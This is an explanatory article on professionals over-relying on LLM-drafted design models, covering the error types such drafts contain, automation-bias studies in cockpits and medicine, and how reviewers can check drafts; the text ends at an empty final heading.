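# Overreliance on AI-Generated Designs: Expert Review, Group Validation and the Cost of Checking

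## AI-generated design models and how professionals check them

Overreliance on AI-generated designs means accepting a wrong design from an AI system, or checking a design less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Most such designs come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that generate text, code or diagrams on request. Engineers, architects and software designers now use LLMs to draft requirements, diagrams and sometimes whole designs. People used to produce these drafts by hand, and colleagues, clients and managers then checked them in a fairly settled order. That order has stayed much the same, but a finished-looking draft can now be ready within minutes, before anybody has thought through its contents.

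### What a design model is

A design model is a structured description of a thing that somebody means to build or run. Take a hospital that wants software for booking appointments. Before programmers start, an analyst usually draws a domain model, which sets out the kinds of things the hospital deals with (classes), the facts it keeps about each (attributes) and the links between them (relations). A very small one has four classes: Patient, Doctor, Clinic and Appointment. Patient has a name and a date of birth, Appointment a start and an end time. In PlantUML, a text notation that a program turns into a drawing, a first draft of the relations might look like this:

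```
Patient "1"    -- "0..*" Appointment
Doctor  "1"    -- "0..*" Appointment
Clinic  "1"    -- "0..*" Appointment
Doctor  "0..*" -- "0..*" Clinic
```

The number beside a class shows how many members of that class can be linked to one member of the class at the other end of the line. The top line therefore means that every appointment belongs to exactly one patient, while a patient can have any number of appointments, including none. Modellers call these numbers multiplicities or cardinalities, and programmers build the database on them. If some appointments need two doctors, software built from this draft can't record the second one.

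Each class, attribute or relation in a design model is an element, a part that can be checked. *NOMAD* (Giannouris and Ananiadou, 2025) uses a design model of Northwind, a sample business database from Microsoft, which has only 21 classes but 212 elements. The review burden is the human time and attention needed to check them. At half a minute per element, one full pass would take about an hour and three quarters.

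*Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* (Seibert, 2026) includes a real exercise similar to the hospital example. It pairs a roughly one-page description of LabTracker, software that doctors use to order tests and patients use to book them, with a human-made reference diagram. One rule in the description is that doctors cannot prescribe tests for themselves. Boxes, lines and multiplicities cannot express this rule, so a modeller has to add it as a written constraint. The reference diagram is also open to argument, because it ties each appointment to exactly one test, although in the description patients book for a requisition, which can hold several tests. Two competent people can draw different diagrams from the same description, so a checker cannot simply compare a draft with a single correct diagram.

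The hospital diagram is a class diagram, one of the types in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), the international standard notation for software. Other UML diagrams show behaviour, such as the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. The Systems Modeling Language (SysML) extends this kind of modelling to products that combine software and hardware. The makers of a hospital scanner might use it to connect requirements, physical parts and interfaces. Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) describes work as a flow of steps and decisions, such as those between a family doctor's referral and the hospital visit.

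Research on LLMs has covered these notations very unevenly. Rahmanian, Sami and Yu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams*, reviewed 64 studies of UML and of entity-relationship diagrams, a similar notation for databases. Class diagrams got the most attention, and most studies had an LLM draw a diagram from text. Few looked at quality assurance. The review left out SysML and BPMN, which separate research communities study, so its findings cover only software and database diagrams.

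### How an LLM drafts one

An LLM generates text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on what came before. PlantUML represents diagrams as text, so any LLM that has seen enough examples of the notation can write a class diagram. The analyst pastes in the hospital's description and some instructions, and a drawing program renders the output.

Seibert reprints a typical set of instructions, by Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck. It lists five steps:

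1. Extract the classes from the description.
2. Extract the attributes of each class.
3. Extract the relations, and look for inheritance, where one class is a special kind of another (a Surgeon is a kind of Doctor).
4. Attach each relation to its classes.
5. Add the cardinalities.

Another instruction is to use "0..*", meaning any number including none, where the description gives no cardinality. Suppose the hospital's whole description is "a patient books an appointment with a doctor at a clinic". An LLM can reasonably read this as exactly one patient, one doctor and one clinic, which accounts for the first three lines of the draft. The fourth line, on how many clinics a doctor works in, has no basis in the description and is simply the default. In the finished diagram, it looks the same as a number that somebody at the hospital supplied.

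More elaborate systems split the work into separate LLM calls. In the NOMAD system, the first call lists classes and attributes, and the second uses that list and the description to add relations. The third merges everything into a strict data format, and the fourth converts the result into PlantUML. An optional fifth call compares the diagram with the description and corrects it. Giannouris and Ananiadou scored the output against a reference diagram on a scale from 0 to 1. On Northwind, splitting the work raised the average from 0.74 to 0.84, and the fifth call raised it to 0.89. On eight small exercises, splitting the work raised the average less, from 0.66 to 0.70. They used GPT-4o, an LLM from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date. *Towards Automated Domain Model Extraction from Source Code* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that other researchers also found that smaller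 steps help, though splitting the requirements can leave more redundant elements in the result.

Every diagram that Giannouris and Ananiadou generated was valid PlantUML, including the ones with wrong relations. Across 34 studies, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) similarly found in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* that LLMs handle the grammar of a notation well but have more trouble with its meaning. Valid syntax is therefore poor evidence that a diagram's contents are right.

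### Verification, validation and the chain of checks

Verification checks that a design is internally correct and meets its stated requirements. Validation checks, with the people concerned, that the design describes what they need. The second line of the hospital draft passes verification but fails validation. It has one doctor per appointment, which matches the description's mention of "a doctor", but the hospital runs joint clinics in which a surgeon and an anaesthetist see the patient together. Rereading the description would not reveal the error, because nobody wrote down that these clinics exist.

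Software can do part of the verification. A parser checks only that the notation is valid, whereas model checking, the main technique in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, explores every state that a formal description of a system can reach and tests whether a given property always holds. For the hospital, the states might be requested, booked, cancelled and attended, and the property might be that a cancelled appointment never becomes an attended one. The guarantee covers only that property, and people still have to judge whether it is the one the hospital cares about.

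Mechanical engineers use "validation" more broadly. In *A team of three*, Pradas Gomez, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2025) apply it to physical simulation of parts such as jet engine structures before manufacture. Much of this is verification under the definitions above, because the simulation tests a part against stated loads. The simulation also gives those engineers an independent test that a domain model doesn't have.

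In most organisations a design passes through some version of four checks.

The first check is the author's self-check, in which the analyst rereads the draft against the description and catches errors such as a missing class, a misspelt attribute, or a relation that would let each patient book only once. An analyst who drew the diagram by hand has already done much of this checking, because drawing a line means deciding what numbers go on it. With an LLM draft, the self-check is the first time any person considers those decisions.

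Next, a peer reviews the draft, usually another modeller who knows the notation better than they know the hospital. The peer tends to find structural faults, such as a class that does too many jobs, or an appointment that stores its end time and its duration separately, so that the two can become inconsistent. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (Liang, Liang and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of what experts look for. To pick reference diagrams, the three researchers separately scored candidates on how well the classes matched the business requirements, whether attributes and methods (the operations a class can perform) fitted their class, whether relations followed the business logic, and how easy the diagram was to read and extend. They discussed any case where two scores differed by more than half a point out of five. They also used a measuring tool, and looked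 more closely at any class with more than 10 attributes or 20 methods. A peer with such a list finds many faults, but knows no more about joint clinics than the analyst does.

In a stakeholder workshop, a receptionist, a nurse and a consultant go through the design with the analyst. This is collaborative validation, in which several people who each hold part of the knowledge check the design together. When somebody asks how to book a joint clinic, the group discovers that the second line of the draft is wrong. The workshop also exposes disagreements, for example when the finance office insists on one named doctor per visit for billing. However, few nurses can read the notation for multiplicities, so a wrong number can go unnoticed for two hours unless the analyst turns it into a sentence ("every appointment has one doctor, is that right?") or walks the group through a real patient's visit.

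In the last step, sign-off, a named person accepts the design and, in regulated professions, takes responsibility for it. That person rarely rechecks all 212 elements. Sign-off mostly catches gaps in the process, such as a workshop that never took place or comments that nobody resolved, so it depends heavily on people having done the earlier checks honestly.

An error that gets past all of these checks is an escaped error, which people find later or never. Giannouris and Ananiadou note that mistakes in a domain model are costly to correct later in development. In the hospital's case, the programmers would have to restructure a live database to allow for the second doctor.

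### Overreliance, automation bias and appropriate reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a feeling, because people also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

Suppose the analyst knows about the joint clinics and notices "one doctor" in the draft, but leaves it because they assume the LLM is right. This is overreliance caused by automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. If the analyst instead never looks at the relations because of a deadline, the same error gets through. This is also overreliance, but haste is enough to explain it without any bias towards machines. The two cases need different remedies, because a warning about automation bias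 doesn't help an analyst who has no time to check.

Automation researchers also distinguish two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as keeping the LLM's wrong relation. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool flagged nothing, such as overlooking a missing class when an automated checker reports no problems.

Underreliance is the opposite of overreliance. An analyst who discards a sound draft and redraws it wastes time. Appropriate reliance means keeping what is right, correcting what is wrong, and checking each part in proportion to its risk.

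A rough sum gives "deserves" some content. Let *p* be the chance that an element is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if it escapes and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of elements are wrong and that a 15-minute check catches 80% of errors. An error in the relation between patients and appointments could put one person's visit in another's record. If repairing it would take 200 hours, the 0.25-hour check saves an expected 0.02 × 0.8 × 200 = 3.2 hours, not counting any harm to patients. For an optional fax number that would take an hour to fix, the expected saving is about one minute, so skipping the check is sensible. The weak point of this calculation is the error rate, *p*, which a professional using a new LLM seldom knows.

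If the analyst accepts the patient relation without reading it, that is overreliance even if the relation turns out to be correct. The check was worth 3.2 hours when the analyst skipped it, and the analyst had no way of knowing that the relation was correct.

Common definitions of overreliance only partly cover this case. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the usual one as adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when one shouldn't. The first half is popular because an experimenter can plant an error and count who accepts it. Used alone, it leaves out people who skip a check when the output happens to be right. For their count of reported AI incidents, they used a broader test, whether people had relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Even so, an incident database contains only cases that somebody noticed, usually because they went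 wrong, so it mostly lacks cases where someone skipped a check and nothing went wrong.

### How many designers use AI

For three years, the Royal Institute of British Architects, or RIBA (2025), has asked members how often their practice uses AI "in any way" on current projects. The share reporting use on at least the occasional project rose from 41% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026.

*AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), RIBA's announcement of the 2026 result as published by the Construction Industry Council, describes the 59% and the 74% in a headline point as practices using AI "for most projects". That is wrong for 2025, when RIBA's own report put use on most projects at 9% and on every project at 5%, or 14% together. *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, by the lawyers Croft and Benz (2026), treats 41%, 59% and 74%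 as one series, starting from use "at least occasionally". The 74% almost certainly also measures at least occasional use, and heavy use is probably much rarer.

"AI" in these surveys also covers far more than LLMs drafting designs. Croft and Benz report that, among the practices that used AI in 2026, 56% used it for early visualisations, 24% for specifications or technical design, and 40% to check compliance with standards and regulations.

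73% of users reported better productivity (the announcement gives 75%), and 57% of those who had assessed their return on investment found it positive. Only 17% agreed that their designs were better because of AI. These figures are the opinions of just under 500 people who chose to respond in 2025, but that alone can't explain such a wide gap between 73% and 17%. The gap also fits what users told RIBA a year earlier, when 16% agreed that AI had made their specifications more accurate and 50% disagreed.

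Construction worldwide is at an earlier stage. *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (Storey, Sawhney and Pitman, 2026) covers 1,883 responses to a survey by the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors. About two-thirds reported some use of AI, but 39% were only running early pilots, 19% used it regularly in particular processes, and around 4% used it widely. For comparison, Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reported a government survey finding that 32% of UK businesses of all kinds used AI, double the year before.

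There is less evidence from mechanical engineering. Pradas Gomez and colleagues assessed 40 research papers on LLMs in engineering design, and only 8 dealt with the later phases, in which engineers decide shapes and dimensions. They also surveyed 54 staff at the aerospace supplier GKN and the truck maker MAN. Nearly all were familiar with LLMs to some extent, but the examples they had seen had no connection to the tools they must use in real product development.

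## What errors generated design models contain

Most errors in an LLM's draft look like ordinary parts of a design, which is easiest to see when the draft is set beside an expert's version of the same text. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for Bulldog, an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that detects landmines and attacks enemy vehicles. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University created the case to teach systems engineering, the work of turning a broad need into requirements and a design that many specialists can share.

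### An expert document and its imitation

The researchers cut the Bulldog documents into about 52 pieces of one or two paragraphs each. They asked three LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude) to write each piece from a description of the vehicle and a short request. Each request ran separately, without access to the LLM's earlier answers. A program called MAUVE compared the results statistically with the expert text and scored them from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (indistinguishable).

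The first set of requests scored 0.0000 for all three LLMs, and adding detail about the content raised the scores to 0.0003 at most. The researchers then added a length limit to each request, such as "no more than four sentences", and the scores rose to between 0.91 and 0.99. They had based the limits on the length of the expert's answers, so the increase probably reflects length and style much more than engineering. Topcu and colleagues warn that the score measures similarity, not quality.

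They then had two people independently compare the highest-scoring set, Claude's at 0.99, with the expert text. A third person combined the findings, and the team looked for counterexamples before settling on three types of failure.

One error is called premature requirement definition. Claude was asked to write parts of a capability document, an early paper that sets out what users need and leaves the exact requirements for later. In over half of 35 such requests, it returned firm requirements with nothing to support them. For the entry headed "Environmental", the expert had written that the vehicle must comply with environmental law and treaties. Claude's version required the vehicle to work between −20 and +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". A designer who took this list as complete might never consider salt water. The two answers also use "environmental" in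 different senses, which is partly the fault of the request, because it didn't specify one.

Unsubstantiated estimates are numbers with no analysis behind them. The expert set the maximum acceptable cost of one vehicle at $0.6 million, while Claude set it at $383 million, more than an F-35 fighter jet costs. The expert allowed $3,500 million for owning and running the whole fleet, and Claude allowed $25 million. Claude's limit for one vehicle was therefore about 15 times its limit for the fleet. Claude produced the two figures in separate requests, which partly explains why they are inconsistent, but each is also badly wrong by itself. Claude gave both figures the correct budget-year labels and a short rationale, as an expert would.

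The third type of error is a propensity to overspecify, in which the LLM adds requirements that nobody asked for. The expert measured protection by the chance of detecting a mine, which had to be above 95%. Claude's version required the vehicle to "prevent and mitigate loss of all protected items", with disease and natural disasters among the threats. Engineers can measure mine detection on a test range, but no test could show that a vehicle meets Claude's requirement.

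Some parts were good. Claude's summary of the vehicle's military purpose was about as informative as the expert's, and its list of ways to transport the vehicle was useful as a suggestion. The study was limited to one teaching case and one answer per request, and the people comparing the texts knew which came from an LLM. The LLMs are several generations old, and a current one would be unlikely to price a small vehicle above a fighter jet. Topcu and colleagues expected the types of failure to outlast the particular mistakes, because a sound figure for a new kind of system requires analysis that an LLM can't copy from existing documents.

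### From broken notation to the wrong problem

The knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the error. The table lists six errors planted in the hospital booking design, ordered roughly from most to least visible.

| Error | In the hospital design | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | A quotation mark is missing after a multiplicity | The drawing program, which reports an error |
| Contradiction between diagrams | The class diagram requires a doctor for every appointment, but in the state diagram an appointment exists as "requested" before anybody has chosen a doctor | Reading the two diagrams side by side |
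| Wrong relation | Doctors are parts of a clinic, so deleting the clinic deletes its doctors | Knowing the symbol, and knowing that doctors stay when a clinic closes |
| Invented number | Every appointment lasts 15 minutes | Asking for the source, or asking a receptionist who books 40-minute first visits |
| Missing element | There is no class for the referral letter that specialist clinics require | The description, if it mentions referrals; otherwise the staff who handle them |
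| Correct answer to the wrong requirement | The waiting list offers a cancelled slot to whoever has waited longest, but the hospital wants the most urgent patient to have it | Knowing what the waiting list is for |

LLMs can repair nearly all syntax errors in design models, but fewer of the errors in content. In *A Validated Dataset and Benchmark for Coherent Multi-Diagram SysML Models*, Aryashad and Jin (2026) took 100 engineering systems, each with five linked SysML diagrams covering its requirements, structure, workflow, states and messages. They damaged one diagram at a time and asked three OpenAI LLMs to repair it. The best of the three, GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 99.8% of the syntax errors when given the drawing program's error message. It repaired 64.3% of the errors that made a diagram's content wrong but still let it render.

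That average combines very different results for wrong and missing content. Sol fixed 94% of relations that pointed to the wrong element and 92% of those that ran backwards, but restored only 40% of deleted relations and 9% of deleted requirements. A checker can compare a wrong relation with the other diagrams, but has nothing to compare when the relation is missing. In one case, Aryashad and Jin had removed the supply-voltage requirement for a car's brake controller. Sol didn't restore it, and reversed a correct relation between two other requirements. The diagram then had two errors but still rendered without problems.

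These figures come from repairing diagrams rather than drafting them. An answer counts as correct only if it restores the damaged part exactly and changes nothing else, so some of the failures may be nearly correct, though the brake controller is not one of those.

Contradictions between diagrams are becoming less common, at least when the LLM receives all the diagrams together. Aryashad and Jin also changed one diagram and asked the LLMs to update the rest to match. Sol left a mismatch in 1% of its answers, compared with 20% for Luna, the weakest of the three. On a score that penalises both missed and unwanted changes, Sol got 100% for renaming an element and 99.3% for removing one, but only 42.7% for adding one. After the researchers added a valve to the structure of a braking system, none of the LLMs changed any other diagram. The expected answer included a new requirement for the valve,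 but the edit hadn't mentioned one, so an engineer might defend leaving it out. In the hospital, the equivalent would be adding a Referral class to the class diagram but leaving referrals out of the booking workflow.

Wrong relations have been harder to eliminate. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied LLMs that write out their reasoning before producing a diagram. They marked every point where the reasoning departed from the description, was unsound, or didn't match the final PlantUML. On 20 textbook exercises, DeepSeek-R1, an LLM from early 2025, made about seven errors per run, nearly half of them mismatches between its written plan and the diagram. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro made about five errors per run, with only six such mismatches across all 20 runs, all of them reversed multiplicities. In the hospital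 draft, such an error would give each patient one appointment and each appointment any number of patients.

The newer LLM did worse in one respect. It produced about one relation per run with no support in the description, up from about 0.4, based on the shares that Rahmanian and colleagues report. Twenty runs are too few to establish a trend, and some of the errors never reached the finished diagram. But if the trend is real, fewer of the remaining errors can be found by a program that compares the plan with the diagram, and more require someone to go back to the description. In a separate test, three small LLMs redrew 13 reference designs, including LabTracker, and scored 68% to 86% on relations and 84% to 91% on classes.

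Liang and colleagues found misjudged relations in nearly all the class diagrams that older LLMs drew for three projects. The researchers ranked a missing relation as critical if the software needs it to work. For instance, without the relation between Patient and Appointment, nobody could book an appointment.

Counting every invented detail as an error overstates the harm. One of the textbook exercises describes a scheduling system for a doctor's office and mentions only "new patient information". DeepSeek-R1 added a date of birth and a gender, and Rahmanian and colleagues counted these as errors because their rule required a supporting passage in the description for every element. Most hospitals would accept a date of birth. But the rule also counts the 15-minute appointment as an error, and that could seriously disrupt a clinic's timetable. Models generated from longer descriptions with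 a more varied vocabulary tended to have somewhat fewer errors. Perhaps such descriptions leave less to guess, in which case a one-sentence description like the hospital's is likely to lead to more errors.

Marini and Krus (2026), in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, review evidence that LLMs use material at the beginning and end of a long input more reliably than material in the middle. A rule about referrals halfway through a 60-page specification may therefore be more likely to be left out of the design than the same rule on the first page, though they found no studies that measure this effect in systems engineering. Based on their survey of the field, they also judge that standard chat tools produce incomplete architecture models that only partly comply with the request, and that LLMs do better when engineers build them into dedicated applications.

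A correct answer to the wrong requirement is the hardest error to measure, because a benchmark's task description is usually assumed to be correct. Aryashad and Jin had GPT-5.5 generate the diagrams for their 100 systems from a shared list of elements, with automatic checks along the way. Human reviewers generally found the results plausible and consistent, and suggested changes only to the wording of the descriptions. This is good evidence that a carefully built process can produce five diagrams that agree with one another. However, an LLM had also written the system descriptions, so there were no customer needs to check the diagrams against, and a mistake like the hospital's waiting list would have passed review.

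### How reliable current LLMs are

In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) presented ENGDESIGN, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, such as control systems, structures and computer chips. They used simulations or test programs to check whether each design met its requirements. The best LLM, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. On a subset of 71 tasks, it reached almost 60% after ten rounds of feedback from the tests. Benchmark scores in engineering design go out of date quickly, so these rates, which describe LLMs from early 2025, are no guide to current ones.

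The benchmark's error categories may last longer. Guo and colleagues sorted the failed designs by hand and allowed more than one cause for each. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the shares were:

- missing engineering knowledge, 31.9%
- breaking a constraint that the task had stated, 31.9%
- applying a textbook solution without adapting it to the task, 15.9%
- making up equations, parameters or other content, 12.4%
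- getting the arithmetic wrong, 6.2%

Checking the arithmetic, an obvious step for a reviewer, would therefore have addressed one of the smallest groups of errors. In these fields, the simulation exposed the failures whatever their cause.

Current LLMs sometimes get very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 LLMs on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Much of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

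A design model has far more than four elements. Suppose, for illustration, that an LLM got each of Northwind's 212 elements right 97% of the time. A draft would contain about six errors on average. Even at 99.9% per element, about one draft in five would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Real error rates for design elements could be higher or lower than those for questions about coffee mugs, and errors in a design tend to cluster. Still, an LLM can get nearly every element right and rarely produce a large design without a mistake.

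Running the same request twice and comparing the answers exposes only the errors that differ between runs. Reitemeyer and Fill (2025), in *Applying Large Language Models in Knowledge Graph-based Enterprise Modeling*, asked ChatGPT-4o to match business concepts to the elements of ArchiMate, a notation for describing how an organisation and its computer systems fit together. The answers varied little from run to run, but they became less reliable on harder tasks. ChatGPT-4o is an old LLM, but any LLM can give a consistent answer that is wrong.

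LLMs are particularly weak with drawings. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving the LLMs more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses. In *StateSight* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can work out a spatial arrangement from an image, misreading the image was the most common source of error, ahead of faulty reasoning.

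This matters little for the hospital's class diagram as long as it stays in PlantUML. It matters more if the analyst uploads a photograph of a whiteboard sketch, and most for architects and mechanical engineers, whose designs are often drawings. If an LLM misreads a dimension on a floor plan, the room will be the wrong size even if every later calculation is correct.

### What a clean draft hides

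People who draft design models by hand tend to leave traces of what they don't know. An analyst who isn't sure how many doctors an appointment can have might leave the number blank or write a question mark. Clumsy notation suggests a beginner, and a part of the diagram with much less detail than the rest suggests somebody ran out of time or knowledge. Reviewers can use these cues to decide where to look first.

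Marking uncertain elements can help a reviewer find more errors in limited time. Suppose a diagram has 200 elements, 10 of them wrong, and the analyst has marked 20 as uncertain, including 7 of the wrong ones. A reviewer with time for only 20 elements could check the marked ones and find up to seven errors. Twenty elements picked at random would contain one error on average.

An LLM's draft usually has no such marks; the default multiplicities in the hospital draft, for example, had none. In the Bulldog text, the absurd vehicle price likewise had the format, vocabulary and even the budget year of a careful estimate. Topcu and colleagues found this polish especially misleading. Aryashad and Jin similarly warn that LLM errors can produce "professional-looking diagrams".

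An LLM presents wrong elements of a design model as neatly as right ones, with no extra effort. A confident expert can also draw a wrong relation neatly, so polish was never proof of quality in human work, but making a model neat used to take time.

Rahmanian and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1 would often repeat a sentence from the description word for word and then add a relation that the sentence didn't support. One exercise described a project that produces a system. DeepSeek-R1 repeated a nearby sentence about how people create and update such products during a project, and then made the system a part of the project, so that deleting the project would also delete the system. A reviewer who checks only the quotation will miss the error, because the quotation is accurate.

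## Why experts under-check automated output

A reviewer who compares an LLM's quotation with the original description does some checking, but people in experiments with automated aids often do none, even when the correct information is on the same screen. Psychologists measured this in simulated cockpits long before LLMs existed, and the idea of automation bias comes from that research.

### Missed events and wrong instructions in the cockpit

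In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier suspected that cockpit computers meant to reduce human error were also creating new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test with 80 students in a simulated aircraft. While using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, the students had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half also had a monitoring aid, which announced these events and displayed what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

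Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

They did this even though they didn't think the aid was infallible. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An LLM could likewise reduce the total errors in a design while adding some that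 the designer would not have made alone.

A student who followed a wrong instruction had either seen the gauge and disregarded it or never looked. To find out which was more likely, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the cockpit computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot has to shut one down. Each student chose 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. The preference for the computer disappeared, and students mostly chose the more reliable source. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. A similar scenario about a car's warning system also showed no overall bias.

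Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them. The evidence is indirect, since reading a scenario at leisure is much easier than steering, and people can look at a gauge without taking it in. If Skitka is right, though, an analyst who accepts "one doctor per appointment" usually hasn't compared the draft with what they know about joint clinics.

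Experience doesn't always prevent under-checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights with opportunities for error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A design reviewer who sincerely reports having checked a relation could be making the same mistake, so a reviewer's memory is weak evidence that a check took place.

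### Watching for errors that rarely come

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operators. The operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions and so spends most of the time waiting for them. Bainbridge cited studies from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. A blog post, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), quotes this passage as a warning to anyone who expects a human driver to take over from a self-driving car in an emergency.

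The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to design review, because a class diagram stays the same while the reviewer takes a break, whereas a control room can change at any moment. But both jobs involve looking for something rare. A reviewer who spends half a minute on each element will come across an error about every 17 minutes if 3% of the elements are wrong. If only 0.1% are wrong, the average gap is more than eight hours, so the reviewer can easily work a whole day without finding an error.

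Checking less as errors become rarer is partly sensible, because each check is less likely to find one. It becomes a problem when reviewers relax so much that more errors escape than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM gets 30 of 1,000 elements wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so six escape. A newer LLM gets only 10 wrong, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches just 30%, so seven escape and the design is slightly worse.

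### Doctors who receive wrong advice from an LLM

Researchers have since repeated the cockpit method with LLMs, planting errors in the advice and measuring what professionals do with it. The clearest example is a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025 and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other 22 received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

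Three assessors scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnoses scored 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the doctors with flawed advice scored an average of about 28 points lower on the affected cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

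The trial had no group working without an LLM, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI advice. In that study, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

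GPT-4o's age matters less here than usual because the researchers chose the errors and were testing the doctors. The result shows that an LLM can mislead trained professionals even when they are free to ignore it and have learned about the risk. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in design work, where a reviewer may face hundreds of elements instead of six cases, and where more than one answer can be right.

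### Anchoring and false confirmation

Anchoring means staying close to the first proposal one sees. It is easiest to measure with numbers, because the final answer shifts towards the suggested figure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied 28 pathology staff, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an estimate from an AI image-analysis program (not an LLM).

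On average, the new answers were about halfway between the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Moving halfway can also be a good strategy, because if an expert guesses too low and the AI too high, the middle can be more accurate than either.

The strategy fails when the expert and the AI are wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true figure is 60%, the pathologist estimates 40% and the AI gives 45%. The AI's figure looks like a supporting second opinion, so the pathologist may settle on 43% with more confidence than before. This is false confirmation, in which advice that matches an expert's mistake reinforces it.

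Rosbach and colleagues compared such cases with others in which the AI's figure was more than 15 points from the expert's mistaken estimate. Participants' average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the two figures were close and 3.24 when they were far apart. In a statistical model, the AI's figure also had more weight than the expert's own when they were close (0.60 against 0.25), and about equal weight when they were far apart (0.43 against 0.47). The weights are less convincing than the confidence ratings, because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a person is following. The comparison also included only cases where the final answer was wrong.

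A study of ear infections that Rosbach and colleagues summarise found that almost no doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

The pathology experiment also tested time pressure. For half of the images, participants had a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred before time ran out. Under this pressure, they relied more on the AI overall (0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49), but the link between agreeing with the AI and following it weakened. Rosbach and colleagues, who had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, suggest that people in a hurry follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

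These two results may reflect a single effect. People who move further towards the AI's figure in every case will show a weaker link on the researchers' measure, even if their confirmation bias is unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence that haste increases reliance than that it reduces confirmation bias.

False confirmation may be a greater danger in design than in pathology. The pathology AI analysed the tissue independently, whereas an LLM often works from the designer's own words. An analyst who wrongly believes that every appointment has one doctor may write "a patient books an appointment with a doctor". The LLM then returns a relation with one doctor, which matches the analyst's belief. This match isn't evidence that the design is correct, because the LLM took the mistake from the analyst's description.

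### What a check costs and what it seems to return

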